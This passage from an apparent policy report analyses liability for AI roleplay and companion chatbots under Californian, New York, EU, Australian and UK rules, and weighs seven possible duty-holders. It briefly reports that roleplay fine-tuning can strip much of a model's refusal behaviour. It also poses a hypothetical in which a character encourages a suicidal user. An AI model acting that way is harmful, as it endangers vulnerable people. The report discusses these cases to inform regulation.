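Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A site could owe $5 million for a single negligent violation affecting 1,000 Californian children, almost as much as Character.AI's revenue for August 2026. Independent audits start by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. At its August rate, Character.AI would take in about $64 million a year, so it would be exempt until then.

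SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in the rules for users known to be minors. It deletes SB 243's requirements for these users, including a reminder every three hours that the character is an AI. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement requirements start on 1 July.

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers anyone who operates or provides a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Such a system remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up conversations on personal matters, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Providers must make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts (New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1701* (2026)).

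ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 banning a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for children from 1 January 2027. A Senate bill that matches this description, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers nearly any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from narrow business and research tools. It sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

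If the signed law has the bill's wording, it will end most roleplay for minors in New York. The bill's banned features include any output suggesting that the companion is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. A chatbot playing a sea captain who misses his wife would break this rule, even in a story with no romance or danger.

Another of the bill's bans could make a character less safe. It stops a companion from using information about a child's mental health that the child shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The aim is presumably to prevent a false sense of intimacy. But if a fifteen-year-old mentioned suicidal thoughts last night, a character that used this information today could violate the ban. California's law handles this better because its definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's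 safety.

The New York bill also voids contract terms that shift an operator's liability to the user in exchange for access. If a court treated OpenRouter as an operator, its clause making account holders "solely responsible" wouldn't protect it from liability under the bill.

### Europe, Australia and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act divides duties between companies that make models and companies that build systems with them. This makes it fit the supply chain of roleplay chat better than the American laws do, but few of its duties concern how a character treats a vulnerable person.

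Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Makers of free and open-source models can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

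Someone who fine-tunes a model can become its provider under the Act, but usually only by using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. A standard estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. A hobbyist who trained it on 100 million tokens of stories, or roughly 750 novels, would use 4.8 × 10¹⁸. The threshold is 50,000 times higher. Yet the experiment by Zhao and colleagues showed that a small amount of roleplay training can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how far a fine-tune has changed a model's safety.

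Two other parts of the Act matter more to users, and both apply to open-source systems too. Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. However, the Act covers systems supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a free program by unpaid volunteers may fall outside it. People who use AI only for personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

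Australia places duties on online services. Codes that took effect for companion chatbots in March 2026 require services to keep sexual content and material that encourages self-harm away from children, and to check users' ages where the risk is high. An earlier standard covers websites that distribute AI models, though it targets content such as child abuse and terrorist material.

The regulator, eSafety, can also require companies to explain their practices. Its 2025 notices to Chub AI and three other companion services produced the figures on staffing and reports described earlier. A regulator can learn a lot this way without reading anyone's chats, but the method only works when there is a company to question.

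The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with one another. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that this includes websites where people share chatbots they have made. The Act therefore covers Character.AI, Janitor AI and Chub AI, which have to assess the risk of illegal content and protect children from material that encourages suicide or self-harm. Its rules on pornography don't cover text-only content, so an erotic chat may not trigger a check that an explicit picture of the same character would.

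A chatbot that shares nothing between users can fall outside the British Act altogether. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

### The three set-ups compared

The table shows who most plausibly has duties under each set of rules. Courts have tested very few of these readings.

| Rules | Set-up A: platform supplies the model | Set-up B: user's key on a platform | Set-up C: everything on the user's computer |
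|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in *Garcia* | Platform, and a model supplier with close ties to it | Platform for its own design; host and router untested | Perhaps the model maker, if the weights count as a defective component |
| California | Platform | Platform; router and host unclear | Probably nobody |
| New York | Platform | Platform; router and host unclear | Probably nobody |
| EU AI Act | Platform for disclosure, model maker for documentation | The same | Model maker for documentation |
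| Australia | Platform | Platform | Websites that distribute models, for the worst material |
| United Kingdom | Platform, if users share characters | Platform, if users share characters | Websites that share cards, but not for the chat |

In set-up B, the platform would be responsible for a model it didn't choose. It can still do most of what the American laws require, because messages pass through its website and it could show a helpline whichever model replies. It has less control over whether the character expresses love to a child or claims to be human. A cautious platform might therefore approve a short list of outside models or stop allowing outside models.

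SillyTavern with a remote model is harder to classify because the provider sells access to a general model, which becomes a companion only when the user adds a character card. California defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, so a prosecutor could argue that the provider makes one available. The provider could reply that it sells text generation and that the user assembled the companion.

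### A free frontend with an altered model

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a permissively licensed open-weight model on dark romances and publishes it. A lonely man in California downloads the model, runs it in SillyTavern and imports a character card written by a stranger. He tells the character that he wants to die, and the character encourages him.

The original model's maker may have met all its duties, since none required it to foresee what a stranger's fine-tuning would do. The hobbyist who fine-tuned it is far below the European threshold and gave the model away. The card author only wrote a story, and the website that listed the card never received the chat. The man himself can hardly be the operator of a service when he is its only user.

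SB 1119 could apply to SillyTavern's developers, because its definition of an operator covers any "person" and it has no exemption for free or open-source software. The best argument for leaving them out is that their program contains no model, so it isn't a chatbot until somebody connects one. But the default connection to AI Horde weakens this argument, because it gives newcomers a working companion without requiring them to choose a model. Changing that default would strengthen the developers' case.

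The wording also seems to cover people the legislature can't have meant to regulate. A volunteer on AI Horde who runs a roleplay model for strangers, some of them Californian, arguably makes a companion chatbot available in the state, as does a father who installs SillyTavern on his daughter's laptop. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue either, but a volunteer who reads the law carefully might still stop hosting the model.

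Ordinary criminal law still applies to all these people. It can punish someone who deliberately encourages a suicide or creates illegal sexual material, but it doesn't require anyone to show the man a helpline.

### Seven places to put the duty

There are at least seven ways to fill these gaps, and they can be combined. The table rates each by whether the responsible party would know of the harm, whether it could prevent it, how much the duty would restrict lawful fiction and reduce privacy, and how easily users could evade it.

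| Who would have the duty | Would they know of the harm? | Could they prevent it? | Cost to fiction and privacy | Can users get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Seldom, unless it also runs the model | Partly, in every set-up | Low for testing, high for blanket refusals | Yes, with an altered model |
| API provider or router | It has the text but knows little about the person | Partly | High if it collects identity documents | Yes, with a home model or a stolen key |
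| Platform | More often than anyone else | Better than anyone else | Moderate, depending on who reads chats | Yes, by changing sites |
| Free frontend's developers | No | A little, through defaults | Low if users can switch the default off | Easily |
| Card author | Knows the card's purpose but not the chats | Only for that card | High if dark fiction is at risk | Yes, by writing a card |
| Adult user | Usually, but perhaps not in a crisis | Usually, but perhaps not in a crisis | None | Not applicable |
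| App store or payment firm | Only from complaints | Only by cutting off a service | High | Yes, with a browser or a local program |

#### Model makers

Garcia's lawyers argue that model makers should be held responsible. Matt Bergman told Law360 that it was "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying the digital infrastructure behind the app. A model's training is the only safeguard that can be present in all three set-ups, and the *CompanionSafe* results suggest that the choice of model makes a large difference to safety.

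Developers of open models object that they can't control what others do with their work. GitHub, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI argued in a 2023 paper on the draft AI Act that rules designed for large companies' products would burden open development. If a small laboratory had to pay for harm done by every altered copy of its model, it would probably stop publishing weights. Roleplayers would then lose the only arrangement in which no company can read their stories, and other people would lose the open models they use for private or scientific work.

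A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It could require a model maker to test how its model responds to a user in real distress during a roleplay, publish the results, and answer only for the version it released. Simulated chats like the Singapore team's would cost little for any company that can afford to train a large model. Platforms and users could then choose a model with some idea of how it behaves as a character, which they can't learn from a general safety score. Fine-tuners could voluntarily run the same tests and put the scores on their model cards.

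#### API providers and routers

In 2023, Microsoft proposed "know your customer" duties for powerful AI services, similar to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. In roleplay, such checks could cover people who use SillyTavern with a remote model, whom no platform can protect. The model provider already has an account for these users and usually a payment method. OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries is a step toward such checks.

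Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) oppose mandatory age and identity checks because they end anonymity for adults. The objection is especially strong for roleplay chat, where the checks would create a record tying a person's legal name to their sexual fantasies. Such records can be stolen, as Muah.ai's customer list was. Checks also don't stop people from using stolen API keys, and they give people another reason to run a model at home instead.

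Providers can help protect users without knowing their names. An outside company could confirm that an account holder is an adult and pass on only a yes or no, as k-ID does for Janitor AI. A router could also run a self-harm classifier and return the score with each reply, in a standard format that any frontend could use to display a helpline. Nobody would have to store the score or read the chat. This would give SillyTavern's users something close to the banner in Claude.ai, if its developers supported the feature and users left it on.

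#### Platforms

Child-safety groups mostly want to place duties on platforms, and they have won the most support. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called New York's new law "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care in place of voluntary commitments. Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates the problem with voluntary limits, which a new owner can drop.

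Providers are divided over chatbot legislation. OpenAI backed California's SB 1119, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Google has helped write state chatbot laws while seeking loopholes (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*). In California, trade associations led by the Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of SB 1119 too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network objected to its costs for startups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

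Cost is a fair concern for a two-person website, although a basic crisis protocol is cheap. Vague rules are a more serious problem because they could push platforms to remove lawful fiction. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A platform that can't tell where that line is will probably ban more than it needs to or shut out everyone under 18. Some of those teenagers will then go to the unmonitored sites that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism described.

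Platforms still do best on the first two tests in the table, so most of the duty belongs with them. Legislators could restrict fiction less by concentrating on what the platform does when a real person seems to be in danger, and on whether a child is in a sexual or romantic chat. A rule against fictional people with feelings protects hardly anyone from either danger. The laws also reduce privacy. SB 1119 requires operators to keep a child's conversations that show a serious risk of self-harm for at least three years. These records could help a grieving family prove its case, but they are very sensitive, and a thief or a bankruptcy court might one day open them.

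#### Defaults in free software

A legal duty on volunteers would be hard to enforce because anyone can change the code, and it might be unconstitutional in the United States. A federal appeals court held in 1999, in a case the EFF helped bring, that source code could be protected speech, but it later withdrew the opinion.

Legislators could instead encourage defaults that protect people who never open the settings, such as the optional helpline message described earlier. A law could state that developers who earn nothing from a program and run no service for it are not operators, and offer the same protection to small commercial projects that ship with a crisis message switched on. Volunteers would then not have to guess whether SB 1119 applies to them. However, a few developers might split a profitable business into a "free" program and a separate paid service to escape the rules. Other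 states could borrow the provision in New York's bill against companies that structure themselves to avoid liability.

#### Card authors

Some character card authors deserve blame. Someone who writes a card to coach strangers in starving themselves knows its purpose, and may know it better than the platform or the model maker does. Britain's Online Safety Act makes it a crime to intentionally encourage serious self-harm, and writing such a card might be an offence.

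If liability didn't require proof of intent, though, it would fall on ordinary writers. A card's writer doesn't choose the model and can't see the chat, and the same card may be harmless with one model and dangerous with another. Garcia's own complaint alleged that custom characters on Character.AI rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. A card also consists of words and ideas, which American courts have refused to treat as products. Graphika found that some people who write eating-disorder characters are ill themselves, so a lawsuit could punish someone who needs treatment.

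Removing a character card is usually a better remedy than suing its author. Criminal liability makes sense for people who intend to harm a real person, or who make material that is illegal no matter who writes it.

#### Users

Many hobbyists would say that an adult who installs a model, picks a card and writes half the story is responsible for the result. OpenRouter's terms also assign responsibility to the user, for commercial reasons. American product law partly supports this view. Conway noted in the Garcia order that a plaintiff who already knew of a product's risks can't blame the harm on a missing warning. Someone who deliberately chose an uncensored model would have trouble claiming not to have known it was uncensored.

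Leaving responsibility with users answers complaints about offensive fiction well and respects people's freedom to read and write alone. It works poorly for a child, or for an adult who has become suicidal since choosing the settings. User responsibility therefore works best alongside some protection that users can set up in advance, such as a helpline or a friend's number that appears when the chat turns to self-harm.

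#### App stores and payment firms

App stores and payment firms can act faster than any legislature. A store can refuse an app or raise its age rating, and a payment firm can stop a platform from selling subscriptions. Stores may also know a child's age from a family account, so one check could serve thousands of apps. According to the Garcia order, Character.AI's app was rated for users aged 12 and over before August 2024. A stricter rating might have warned some parents.

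Meta has campaigned for laws that make app stores check ages. Apple has objected that it would have to collect sensitive data from everybody, including people who only want a weather app. California's age signal is a compromise because apps receive an age bracket, not an identity document.

Payment firms are a worse choice for this responsibility. In July 2025 the online game shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment companies raised concerns, following a campaign by the Australian group Collective Shout. Much of the hidden work was legal, and its authors couldn't appeal to anyone who had read it. The EFF has long argued that financial companies shouldn't decide which lawful speech stays available, and a card company has no way to tell a novel about abuse from an advertisement for it.

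This kind of pressure is also poorly targeted. It is strongest in set-up A, where a company needs subscribers and already has legal duties. It can reach the platform or the provider in set-up B, but users may have other ways to pay. It has no effect on a free program that people download from a code-sharing website and run at home.
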